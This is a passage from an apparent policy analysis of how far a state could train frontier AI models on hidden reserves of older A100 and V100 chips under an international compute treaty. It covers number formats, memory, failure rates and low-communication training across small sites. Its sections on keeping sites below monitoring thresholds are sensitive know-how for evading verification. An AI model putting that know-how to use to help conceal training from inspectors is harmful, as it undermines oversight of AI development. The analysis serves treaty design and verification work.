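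*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason not to extend the high rates. It attributes most of the past decade's gains to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which GPT-3 and every later model in the first table already used. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. Without that switch, the gain is only about tenfold. The study also finds that larger runs gain more, so a small hidden cluster might benefit less than a large one. But it covers only the main phase of training, and much of DeepSeek-R1's advantage in reasoning came from a later phase.

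A range of 2 to 3 times a year therefore seems the most defensible. At that rate, roughly 330 to 1,500 A100s would be enough to train a model that matches GPT-4's performance. This is 100 to 480 H100-equivalents, well above the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, but few enough to buy from a few dealers. The calculation assumes that the people running the chips know the best current methods. They could learn many of these from published papers and open models, though companies keep some secret.

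Algorithmic progress makes every chip more useful, so it would not help old chips catch up with new ones. It matters to a treaty because treaty limits are fixed. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved each year, matching GPT-4 at the end of 2026 would still take more than the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but if it fell to a third each year, that would take less than a third of the cap. Restrictions on research could slow this progress, but they would not remove methods that are already public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand over time. At the faster rate, the number of A100s needed would fall from 330 at the end of 2026 to about 110 a year later, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of old chips to keep the same level of performance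 out of reach.

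## Missing number formats and ageing software

DeepSeek trained its models partly in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that neither the A100 nor the V100 supports. The V100 also lacks BF16, the 16-bit format in which most large models now train. So far, the lack of shorter formats has hurt the A100 less than rated speeds suggest, because real training runs get only part of the rated speedup from those formats. The V100 is at a greater disadvantage because NVIDIA is also dropping support for it in new software.

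### How a format divides its bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range of sizes the format can express, and the fraction bits set how finely it separates neighbouring numbers. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 spends more of them on precision and BF16 spends more on range. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, list the limits at full precision:

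- FP16 runs from about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.6 × 10⁴.
- BF16 runs from about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Developers also use FP32, an older 32-bit format, for the steps that need the most accuracy.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Oldest chip here with fast arithmetic in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | V100 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | A100 |
| FP8 (DeepSeek's version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | H100 |
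| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Blackwell |

FP4 has four bits, so it can represent only zero and seven magnitudes, from 0.5 to 6. Developers make it usable by giving each small block of numbers its own multiplier.

A chip can imitate a number format it lacks by rounding numbers to values that format can represent and then calculating in a longer format, but this does not make it faster. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), earlier research on 4-bit training did this using BF16 arithmetic.

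### Why small gradients vanish in FP16

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the model's error (its "loss") would change if the parameter changed slightly. Many gradients are tiny. FP16 stores values below 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ with reduced precision and rounds those below about 2⁻²⁴, or 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, to zero. Training can't improve a parameter whose gradient is always zero.

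Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described the standard remedy, called loss scaling. For a gradient of 2⁻²⁶, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, it works like this:

1. Without scaling, FP16 rounds the gradient to zero.
2. The software instead multiplies the loss by 8 before it calculates any gradients. Gradients are proportional to the loss, so this one becomes 2⁻²³, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which FP16 can store.
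3. The software converts the result to FP32 and divides it by 8, which restores 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.
4. It then updates an FP32 copy of the parameters.

The FP32 copy matters because a small update can also disappear when added to a large parameter. In FP16, 1 + 0.0001 rounds to 1, since the next number the format can represent is 1.00098. A speech model that Narang and colleagues trained without the FP32 copy lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms.

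One of their image networks failed to train in FP16 without scaling, but a scaling factor of 8 was enough for it to reach 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Larger factors can make numbers too large for FP16. For example, multiplying a gradient of 1 by 65,536 gives a number above the format's maximum of 65,504, which the chip records as infinity. Training software therefore adjusts the factor as it runs, lowering it and skipping an update whenever a number overflows.

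One scaling factor may not suit every gradient in a model. In a worked example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the gradients in a network's first layer were zero without scaling, and 35.9% were still zero with a factor of 65,536. BF16 avoids the problem because it has almost the same range as FP32.

### How much speed the missing formats cost

An H100's peak 16-bit speed is about 3.2 times an A100's. If the H100 trains in FP8 and the A100 stays at 16 bits, the ratio rises to about 6.3 (1,979 versus 312 teraFLOP/s).

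FP8 speeds up only the large matrix multiplications, so a run as a whole gains less than they do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claims that FP8 "theoretically doubles" the speed of the multiplications that use it. If these took 60% of a run's time, doubling their speed would shorten the run by 30%. DeepSeek kept several sensitive parts of the model in BF16 or FP32, including the attention calculations, which relate each token to the others.

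DeepSeek also had to work around a weakness in its H800 chips, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2%, so the engineers regularly moved partial sums to slower, more precise circuits. With this workaround, FP8 changed the loss by less than 0.25% relative to BF16 in trials on two smaller models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training, although NVIDIA's software had supported it for some time.

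Measured gains from FP8 are well below a factor of two. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that FP8 cut total training time by 7% to 22%, a speed-up of 1.08 to 1.28 times. In single-layer tests on an H100, published in *TorchAO* (2025), FP8 ran at about 0.7 to 1.5 times the speed of BF16. It was slower for small matrices because converting the numbers took more time than the faster arithmetic saved.

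With a speed-up of 1.08 to 1.28, an H100 would be 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as an A100. The A100 would then be worth 0.25 to 0.29 of an H100 in training, compared with the 0.32 used for the totals in earlier sections.

Results from a very large model support this. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOP/s per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. LLaMA-65B's 48% utilisation is about 150 trillion FLOP/s per A100, so the H100 was only about 2.5 times as fast. This comparison overstates the A100's relative speed, because DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model and would run less efficiently on A100s than LLaMA, which is dense.

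#### Four-bit training

FP4 could widen the gap much further. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by NVIDIA researchers, puts the peak speed of FP4 at four times that of BF16 on GB200 chips and six times on GB300 chips. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, the company's version of the format, and compared it with an FP8 model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model did somewhat worse at coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, and its loss was slightly more than 1.5% higher by the end of training. The study did not try to measure speed.

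NVIDIA has since used the format at a much larger scale, so FP4 training is no longer just an experiment, at least at the company that designs the chips. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a sparse model trained on 20 trillion tokens, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of which are active for each token. The team kept the final 15% of the network and several other parts in longer formats. At three points during training, it also ran a copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and the loss differed between the two versions by less than 0.4% on average.

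Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured the speed of training an 8-billion-parameter model on GB200 chips. Each chip processed 18,800 tokens a second in BF16 and 27,600 with NVIDIA's FP4 software, or 1.47 times as many. Hu's fastest custom version reached 37,900, or 2.0 times the BF16 speed, which is half the theoretical gain. The faster custom methods also reduced accuracy somewhat, and one that ran at 37,200 tokens a second finished with a loss 2.1% higher than in BF16.

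The table combines these measurements with the chips' peak speeds. It assumes that old and new chips reach the same share of their peak 16-bit speed before any gain from shorter number formats.

| Comparison | Gap at 16 bits | Peak gap when the new chip uses its shortest format | Gap with measured gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 (FP8) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.4 to 4.1 |
| A100 and GB200 (FP4) | 8 | 32 | 12 to 16 |
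| V100 and H100 (FP8) | 7.9 | 15.8 | 8.5 to 10 |
| V100 and GB200 (FP4) | 20 | 80 | 29 to 40 |

The measured gaps will probably grow as software improves. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) estimates that FP8 could become the standard for training by around 2028. This would make old chips less competitive, but it would not reduce the FLOP they can perform or the size of model they can train under a fixed treaty limit.

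### Does FP16 make large runs unstable?

A V100 cluster would have to train in FP16 or the much slower FP32. Two large projects had trouble with FP16, though the format may not have been the only cause in either case.

Meta trained OPT-175B in FP16, even though its A100s supported BF16. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the model's loss began to rise instead of falling, the loss-scaling factor also collapsed toward zero. They recovered by lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and restarting from a point before the factor collapsed. The instability could have caused the collapse, rather than the other way around, because any sudden growth in the model's numbers would cause overflows and force the factor down.

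BigScience's experience is more direct evidence. Before BLOOM, the team tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16 on V100s. The run diverged, and the same design later trained cleanly in BF16, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. For BLOOM, the team used A100s and a BF16 version of the software that updates the parameters, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. More than the number format changed between the two models, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

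The main counterexample is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on V100s and so almost certainly in FP16. Training a model of that size in FP16 is evidently possible, but it carries a higher risk of lost time.

BF16 does not guarantee stability either. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) reports that 18 of 188 short BF16 runs (about 10%) diverged. None of 70 runs diverged in TF32, which has the same range as BF16 and three more fraction bits. If TF32 runs also had a 10% failure rate, the chance of 70 successes in a row would be less than one in a thousand. The A100 supports TF32 at half its 16-bit speed, so operators could switch to TF32 for a difficult stretch of training. However, some failures have nothing to do with precision. Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged at one point during training, and switching everything to BF16 did not fix it.

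#### Where FP16 works better

In reinforcement learning, FP16's extra precision can be more useful than BF16's range. A model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and train with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and these differences accumulate over a long answer.

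Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. They used eight A100s to test several training methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time. In BF16, all but one of the methods designed to cope with the mismatch eventually collapsed. The exception reached 95% accuracy on the training problems, while a simple method in FP16 reached 99%. FP16 also did better than BF16 with a dense 14-billion-parameter model and a sparse 30-billion-parameter model.

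This removes one of the V100's disadvantages for this kind of work but does not give it an advantage, since newer chips support FP16 too. The models were also small by current standards. Qi and colleagues warn that extremely large models might overflow FP16's range, although they expect that engineers can solve this.

### Could the A100 train with 8-bit integers?

The A100 multiplies 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed. If a state could train entirely with 8-bit integers, the gap with an H100 using FP8 would shrink from 6.3 times back to 3.2.

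Integers are harder to train with than floating-point numbers because they are evenly spaced. If the largest number in a group is 1,000 and the format has 127 positive steps, each step is worth about 7.9, and anything below about 3.9 rounds to zero. A floating-point format has finer steps near zero, where most gradients lie. *Jetfire* (2024) presents a method for training transformers with 8-bit integers that reduces this problem by scaling small blocks of numbers separately, so a large value makes the steps coarser only in its own block. The paper reports tests on translation, image classification and language generation, and gives as a reason for using integers that only Hopper chips supported FP8 training.

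As with FP8, faster multiplication speeds up only part of training. In *Distribution Adaptive INT8 Quantization for Training CNNs* (2021), integer versions of the main operation in an image network ran 1.76 to 1.94 times as fast as FP16, but the time for a complete training step fell only from 87.4 to 72.6 units, making it 1.2 times as fast. If language-model training sped up by the same factor, each A100 would contribute about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in the reference run instead of 9.4 × 10²⁰.

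None of the large A100 runs in the previous section used integer training. A state would have to show that the method works at a new scale, and one failed run could waste more time than the method saved. Integer training is not an option on the V100.

### Running old chips on old software

AI programs for NVIDIA's chips depend on CUDA, the company's programming platform. It includes a toolkit that translates programs into instructions for a particular chip and a driver that lets the computer operate the chip. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* sets out what is happening to the V100's generation, Volta:

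- Developers cannot use version 13.0 or later of the toolkit to build programs for Volta. Version 12.9 still works.
- The 580 series is the last set of drivers to support Volta, and NVIDIA will maintain it until mid-2028.
- Programs built with older toolkits will continue to run on any chip that the installed driver supports.

The chips will still work after NVIDIA stops fixing bugs and security flaws in their driver in 2028. The lack of fixes will matter less to a secret facility with no internet connection than to a commercial cloud.

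Other software has also started to drop support for older chips. *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, from the widely used AI framework PyTorch, explains that PyTorch could not update because one of NVIDIA's libraries had dropped Volta. PyTorch 2.11 still has a build for Volta, based on the older CUDA 12.6. Modular, another software maker, also removed support for older chips from its standard packages but lets users add it back. A state could therefore keep a V100 cluster on a fixed, fairly recent set of software and save copies of everything it needed before support ended. The A100 faces no comparable cut-off yet, since all three CUDA builds of PyTorch 2.11 support its generation.

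Missing specialised code is a bigger problem than the end of software updates. FlashAttention saves memory, which helped the Falcon team avoid repeating calculations, but its second version requires an Ampere chip or newer, and its third targets Hopper. Without such code, a V100 cluster might have to repeat calculations to save memory, which would waste about a quarter of its work. Programmers could write an equivalent for the V100, but they would also have to write V100 code for other parts of new model designs.

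There is no good public estimate of what this porting would cost. A team of 20 engineers at $300,000 a year each, for example, would cost $6 million a year. A hidden reserve of 10,000 V100s has the rated speed of about 1,260 H100s. Those H100s would cost $39 million at the price that Scher and colleagues give for 2025, so the engineers would be affordable. For 500 V100s, the same team would cost about three times as much as the equivalent H100s. Porting therefore makes more financial sense for large reserves, or for states that can share the finished software among several sites. More people would also know about the project, and any of them could report it to inspectors.

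## Limits of memory, interconnect and reliability

A large model needs hundreds or thousands of chips working together. Their combined memory has to hold the model, their links have to carry data fast enough to keep them busy, and the run has to survive failures. Memory sets a minimum number of chips, but a cluster big enough to break the proposed treaty limit in 100 days would have several times that minimum. Slow links and failures would mainly make the run take longer, but a single job on around 100,000 A100s could spend most of its time restarting.

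### What has to fit in memory

In training, a model takes up much more memory than its parameters alone. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up what a chip must store when it trains in FP16 with Adam, a standard optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into updates). Each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for an FP32 copy of the parameter
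- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB of memory. This would fill 200 A100s with 80 GB each, or 500 V100s with 32 GB each. With the smaller-memory versions (40 GB and 16 GB), it would fill 400 A100s or 1,000 V100s.

Chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results needed later to calculate gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 32 passages of 1,000 tokens at once takes about 60 GB for activations, compared with 24 GB for the weights, gradients and optimizer states. Recalculating most activations instead of storing them reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds a third to the computation. Some memory is also wasted in gaps too small to use. In extreme cases, training ran out of memory with over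 30% still free.

If every chip holds a complete copy of the model, a 32 GB V100 can't train much more than 1.4 billion parameters. The ZeRO method instead divides the 16 bytes needed per parameter among the chips, so 1,024 chips could hold a trillion-parameter model with 16 GB on each. Chips then fetch parameters from each other as needed, which increases communication by about 50%.

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference run takes about 1,060 A100s or 2,650 V100s. If the chips are the larger-memory versions, either group has about 85 TB of memory in total, five times what training a trillion-parameter model needs before counting activations.

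Memory constrains small clusters more when they train sparse models, because they have to store the inactive parameters too. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, would need 8.8 TB of memory, or 110 A100s, while a dense model with the same 55 billion active parameters would need 11 A100s. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes how owners can exceed the limit by moving data to the server's ordinary memory or solid-state drives, but the transfers are slow. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier systems that spent up to half of their training time on them, and Huawei's PanGu-Σ, which used this approach, probably ran at about 4% utilisation.

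### What the links have to carry

Developers combine several ways of dividing a model among chips. The table shows how much data each chip would send in one training step for a dense model with GPT-3's dimensions (175 billion parameters in 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide). The figures are calculated for 1,024 A100s that hold 16 copies of the model and process 4 million tokens per step. Each copy occupies eight servers of eight chips.

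| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips exchange | Sent per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Copies of the model train on different text | Gradients, once per step | 10 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each server holds some of the layers | Activations going forward, gradients coming back | 12 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | The chips in a server share every layer | Partial results, several times per layer | 520 GB |
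| Expert parallelism | Chips hold different parts ("experts") of a sparse model | Activations for each token, sent to its experts and back | None in a dense model |

The first figure comes from a formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). When N chips add up their data and all receive the result, each chip sends 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N times the size of its own data. Here 16 chips each hold 5.5 GB of gradients, so each sends about 10 GB.

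Communication time depends on the link between chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's A100 clusters, whose servers have network connections of 1,600 gigabits a second, or 25 GB/s per chip. Inside a server, an A100 can send data at 300 GB/s, half of its two-way link speed. At 35% utilisation, the computation in one training step takes about 38 seconds, and sending the gradients over the network adds less than half a second. The tensor-parallel traffic would take 21 seconds over the network but only 1.7 seconds inside a server, so developers keep that traffic inside the server.

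When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two V100 servers, each chip's speed fell to about 5 trillion FLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak. V100s sold as plug-in cards would have a similar problem even within one server, because their connection is only about a tenth as fast as that of the server version.

When tensor parallelism is confined to servers, A100 clusters can grow to thousands of chips without losing speed per chip. The highest utilisation among the runs described earlier, 55%, came from a cluster of 12,288 chips, and Falcon-180B's training run reached about 48% on a network a quarter as fast as those in Meta's clusters. For V100s, Rajbhandari and colleagues report over 38 trillion FLOP/s per chip when training a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 chips. That is 30% of peak, or about 23% if the figure counts repeated work.

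#### Why large sparse models suffer most

A server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for the training state of 40 billion parameters. A current rack with 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 TB, enough for about 840 billion. A 550-billion-parameter sparse model could keep all its experts within one such rack, where every chip has a fast link to every other. On A100s, the same model would need at least 14 servers, and most of the traffic between experts would cross the slower network between servers.

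Suppose a sparse model has 50 billion active parameters and 60 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and sends every token to eight experts per layer. Each token then generates about 31 MB of traffic over a complete training step. An A100 at 35% utilisation takes 2.7 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so it would have to send about 11 GB/s to keep pace. If it could send data at 25 GB/s, the transfers would take nearly half as long as the arithmetic. If the chips could not compute and transfer data at the same time, utilisation would fall from 35% to about 24%. A GB200 chip does the arithmetic eight times as fast and so needs 92 GB/s, but its links inside the rack can carry 900 GB/s.

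Good engineering can reduce the slowdown caused by traffic between servers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in eight-chip servers and limited this traffic by sending each token to experts on no more than four servers. A state could use the same published technique on A100s.

### How often a large cluster would fail

In most training systems, one broken chip stops the whole job. The two failure studies behind Epoch AI's lifetime estimate imply that each chip fails on average once every 2.9 years or once every nine years. With 100,000 chips, that means a failure every 15 or 47 minutes.

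Neither study covered A100s, but their results closely match data from Meta's A100 clusters. Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of work on about 24,000 A100s in the two clusters. The larger one had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. With eight chips per server, that is an average of one failure per chip every 3.4 or 9.4 years. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 or 49 minutes.

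To limit the damage, developers regularly save the state of the run, which they call checkpointing. After a failure, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. Frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work but take time themselves. Kokolis and colleagues give a formula for the best compromise:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

With a failure every 47 minutes and saves that take 10 seconds, the best interval between saves is about four minutes. The table uses their related formula for the share of time a cluster spends on useful training, assuming 10-second saves and 10-minute restarts.

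| A100s in one job | Time between failures | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,060 | 24 to 75 hours | 98% to 99% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 to 7.9 hours | 89% to 95% |
| 25,000 | 1.0 to 3.2 hours | 77% to 91% |
| 100,000 | 15 to 47 minutes | 25% to 72% |

The 25% figure is rough and probably too low, because the formula is accurate only when stoppages are short compared with the time between failures. Fast saves matter at this size, since the 72% would fall to about 46% if saving took five minutes. V100s would do worse, because it would take 250,000 of them to match the rated speed of 100,000 A100s, and there would be a failure every 6 to 19 minutes.

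Meta has since tried training at this scale with newer chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training. An earlier 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time training. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, and assuming eight GPUs per server, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail only every 50 minutes. The larger cluster therefore seems to have been less reliable per chip, and a state building its first cluster of this size might have the same problem.

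Salpekar and colleagues reduced the losses by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. With a 3-minute stall, failures every 15 to 47 minutes would leave 80% to 94% of the time for training.

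#### Spares and bad servers

Without repairs, a 100-day run would use up spares equal to 3% to 9% of the cluster. Repairs would reduce that number, but each failure takes an eight-chip server out of use until someone fixes it. Salpekar and colleagues found that requesting replacements from Meta's general pool could take up to five minutes, and that keeping spare GPUs switched on avoided most of that delay.

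A few servers cause a disproportionate share of job failures. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers, between 1% and 2% of each cluster, that kept failing after passing routine checks. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. A collection of used servers from several owners would probably contain more such servers, and the new operators would lack the repair records that help to find them.

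Old chips might also fail more often than Meta's did, but there is little evidence on how much more. The failure rate in Meta's larger cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days over the year, mainly because of a software bug, faulty network links and new checks that caught more problems. At the highest rate, a cluster of 100,000 A100s would have a failure about every seven minutes. If each failure stopped the whole cluster for 10 minutes, a training run would make very little progress.

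### Training across separate sites

A hidden reserve would be easier to conceal in several small buildings than in one large one. Ordinary data parallelism needs a fast connection between them because the copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", makes the exchanges much less frequent:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different text for a fixed number of steps, such as 30.
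2. It calculates how far each parameter has moved since the last exchange and sends these changes to the others.
3. The sites average the changes and use a second optimiser to apply the result to the shared model.
4. Every site continues from the updated model.

If sites exchange data every 30 steps instead of every step, they send about a thirtieth as much, and they can also compress it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with participants who could join and leave freely. Each participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are Blackwell chips. From every block of 4,096 parameter changes, the software sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This cut each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

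The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in ordinary data centers. Lidin and colleagues tested all five the same way. The FLOP figures are calculated from parameter and token counts.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Where it trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Internet, up to 14 servers | 32.7% |
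| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Internet | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | One data center | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | One data center | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less compute, so training over the internet does not seem to have wasted much compute. The comparison is rough, because the models used different data, and Covenant-72B scored lower than both data-center models on four of the seven tests. Training it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a single run.

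In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers tested a version that also copes with failures. Each group of chips works at its own pace, so slow or broken groups don't hold up the rest. Models with up to 9 billion parameters trained this way performed as well on average as models trained the ordinary way. In a simulation with 150,000 chips, each failing once a year, the chips used 88% of their capacity for useful work when run as one group and 98% when split into eight. The simulation assumes that a group recovers in tens of seconds, much faster than Meta's 10 minutes.

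The researchers also combined two generations of Google's TPUs in one run without hurting the model, which would help a state whose reserve contained both V100s and A100s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances.

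Other researchers are less positive. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that the combined update is worse because the sites average their changes so rarely. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the exchanges still need a lot of bandwidth and suffer when a site is slow. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most studies measured only how well models predict text, though Google's team notes that this study's own version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. After further training, one of Google's DiLoCo models scored 18.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 21.4% for the ordinarily trained version, but did much better at mathematics.

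#### How small the sites could be

Each site must hold a complete copy of the model, so memory sets its minimum size. A 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.15 TB of memory, which would just fit on 16 A100s with 80 GB each if activations took up little space. Those 16 chips equal 5 H100-equivalents, well below the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. About 66 such sites would together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference run.

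Slower chips leave more time for communication because each round of computing takes longer. With Covenant-72B's settings, a site with 16 A100s would need about 50 minutes for each round of 30 steps. Uploading 2 GB at one gigabit a second takes 16 seconds, and downloading the updates from 65 other sites would take about 17 minutes, some of it while the chips were still working. But Google used only eight copies of the model in most of its tests, and the model's quality might suffer with 66.

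A few larger sites would be a safer choice for the state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because a site with, for example, 5,000 chips could contribute to a large distributed run. A reserve of 100,000 A100s could occupy 20 such sites. Each would still need a fast internal network, and a trillion-parameter model would need at least 200 A100s at every site. Low-communication training therefore removes the need to gather all the chips in one place, but it does not make scattered individual servers useful for the largest models.

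### Hard limits and combined efficiency

Insufficient memory and frequent failures can stop a training run altogether, while the other limits in this section only slow it down. A site can't train a model that doesn't fit in its chips' memory unless it accepts very slow transfers to other storage. A single job can't make progress if failures occur faster than it can restart, but dividing the job into independent groups avoids this problem.

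Combined efficiency is the useful arithmetic in a run as a share of what all the chips, including spares, could do at peak speed. It is the product of utilisation while running, the share of time spent training, and the share of chips that are not spares. The utilisation figures come from the dense-model runs and exclude repeated work.

| Cluster | Utilisation while running | Time spent training | Chips not held as spares | Combined efficiency |
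|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25,000 A100s | 30% to 48% | 77% to 99% | 91% to 97% | 21% to 46% |
| 100,000 A100s, all stopping at each failure | 30% to 45% | 25% to 72% | 91% to 97% | 7% to 31% |
| 100,000 A100s in independent groups | 30% to 45% | 80% to 94% | 91% to 97% | 22% to 41% |
| Up to 25,000 V100s | 23% to 30% | 77% to 98% | 91% to 97% | 16% to 29% |

These figures could be up to a third lower for a large sparse model if the chips could not communicate and compute at the same time. The V100 range also leaves out time lost to instability in FP16.

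The reference run's 35% is therefore realistic for a well-run A100 cluster of up to 25,000 chips, but optimistic for V100s and for very large reserves. For 100,000 A100s, 20% to 40% is a reasonable range, provided the operators divide the chips into independent groups. Over 100 days, that range would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 9.4 × 10²⁵ in the reference run.

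## What share of a current frontier run old chips could deliver

In the reference run, the world's surviving older AI chips would together perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly twice the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. No government could gather them all, but one that hid a tenth of them could deliver about a fifth of Astra's training compute, which is more than 200 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

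### How large a frontier run is now

A frontier run is a training run of the size used for the most capable models of its time. Developers rarely publish how much compute these runs take, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A newer figure is nearly twice as high. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *The New York Times* as reporting that GPT-6 Astra used "nearly an octillion" calculations (just under 10²⁷) and that GPT-1, from 2018, used 18 quintillion. He calls this a 50-million-fold increase, which would make Astra's total about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 2026, so a larger run may exist.

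Extrapolating from Grok 4 gives a much higher number. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4 to 6 times). At those rates, frontier training compute would grow from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to about 5 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026 (range: 4 to 7 × 10²⁷).

A figure of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is probably too high for a run that has already finished. Training compute rose about 50-fold in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch expected growth to return to the earlier trend, though perhaps not for long. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 1.67 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 35% utilisation,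 more than the roughly 1.5 million in the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The calculations below therefore use 10²⁷ FLOP as the size of a current frontier run, with a range from 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) to 5 × 10²⁷ (the extrapolation).

### The calculation and its inputs

The share of a target run that a stock of chips could deliver is:

share = (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds) ÷ FLOP in the target run

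For a mixed stock, it is easier to count in H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The other inputs are uncertain:

| Input | Central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's legacy stock, end of 2026 | 730,000 H100-equivalents | 400,000 to 1.5 million | NVIDIA's sales, chip failure rates and other makers' output |
| Utilisation | 35% | 20% to 40% | Published A100 runs and failure rates in large clusters |
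| Duration | 100 days | 2 to 9 months | Epoch AI's assumption for frontier runs |
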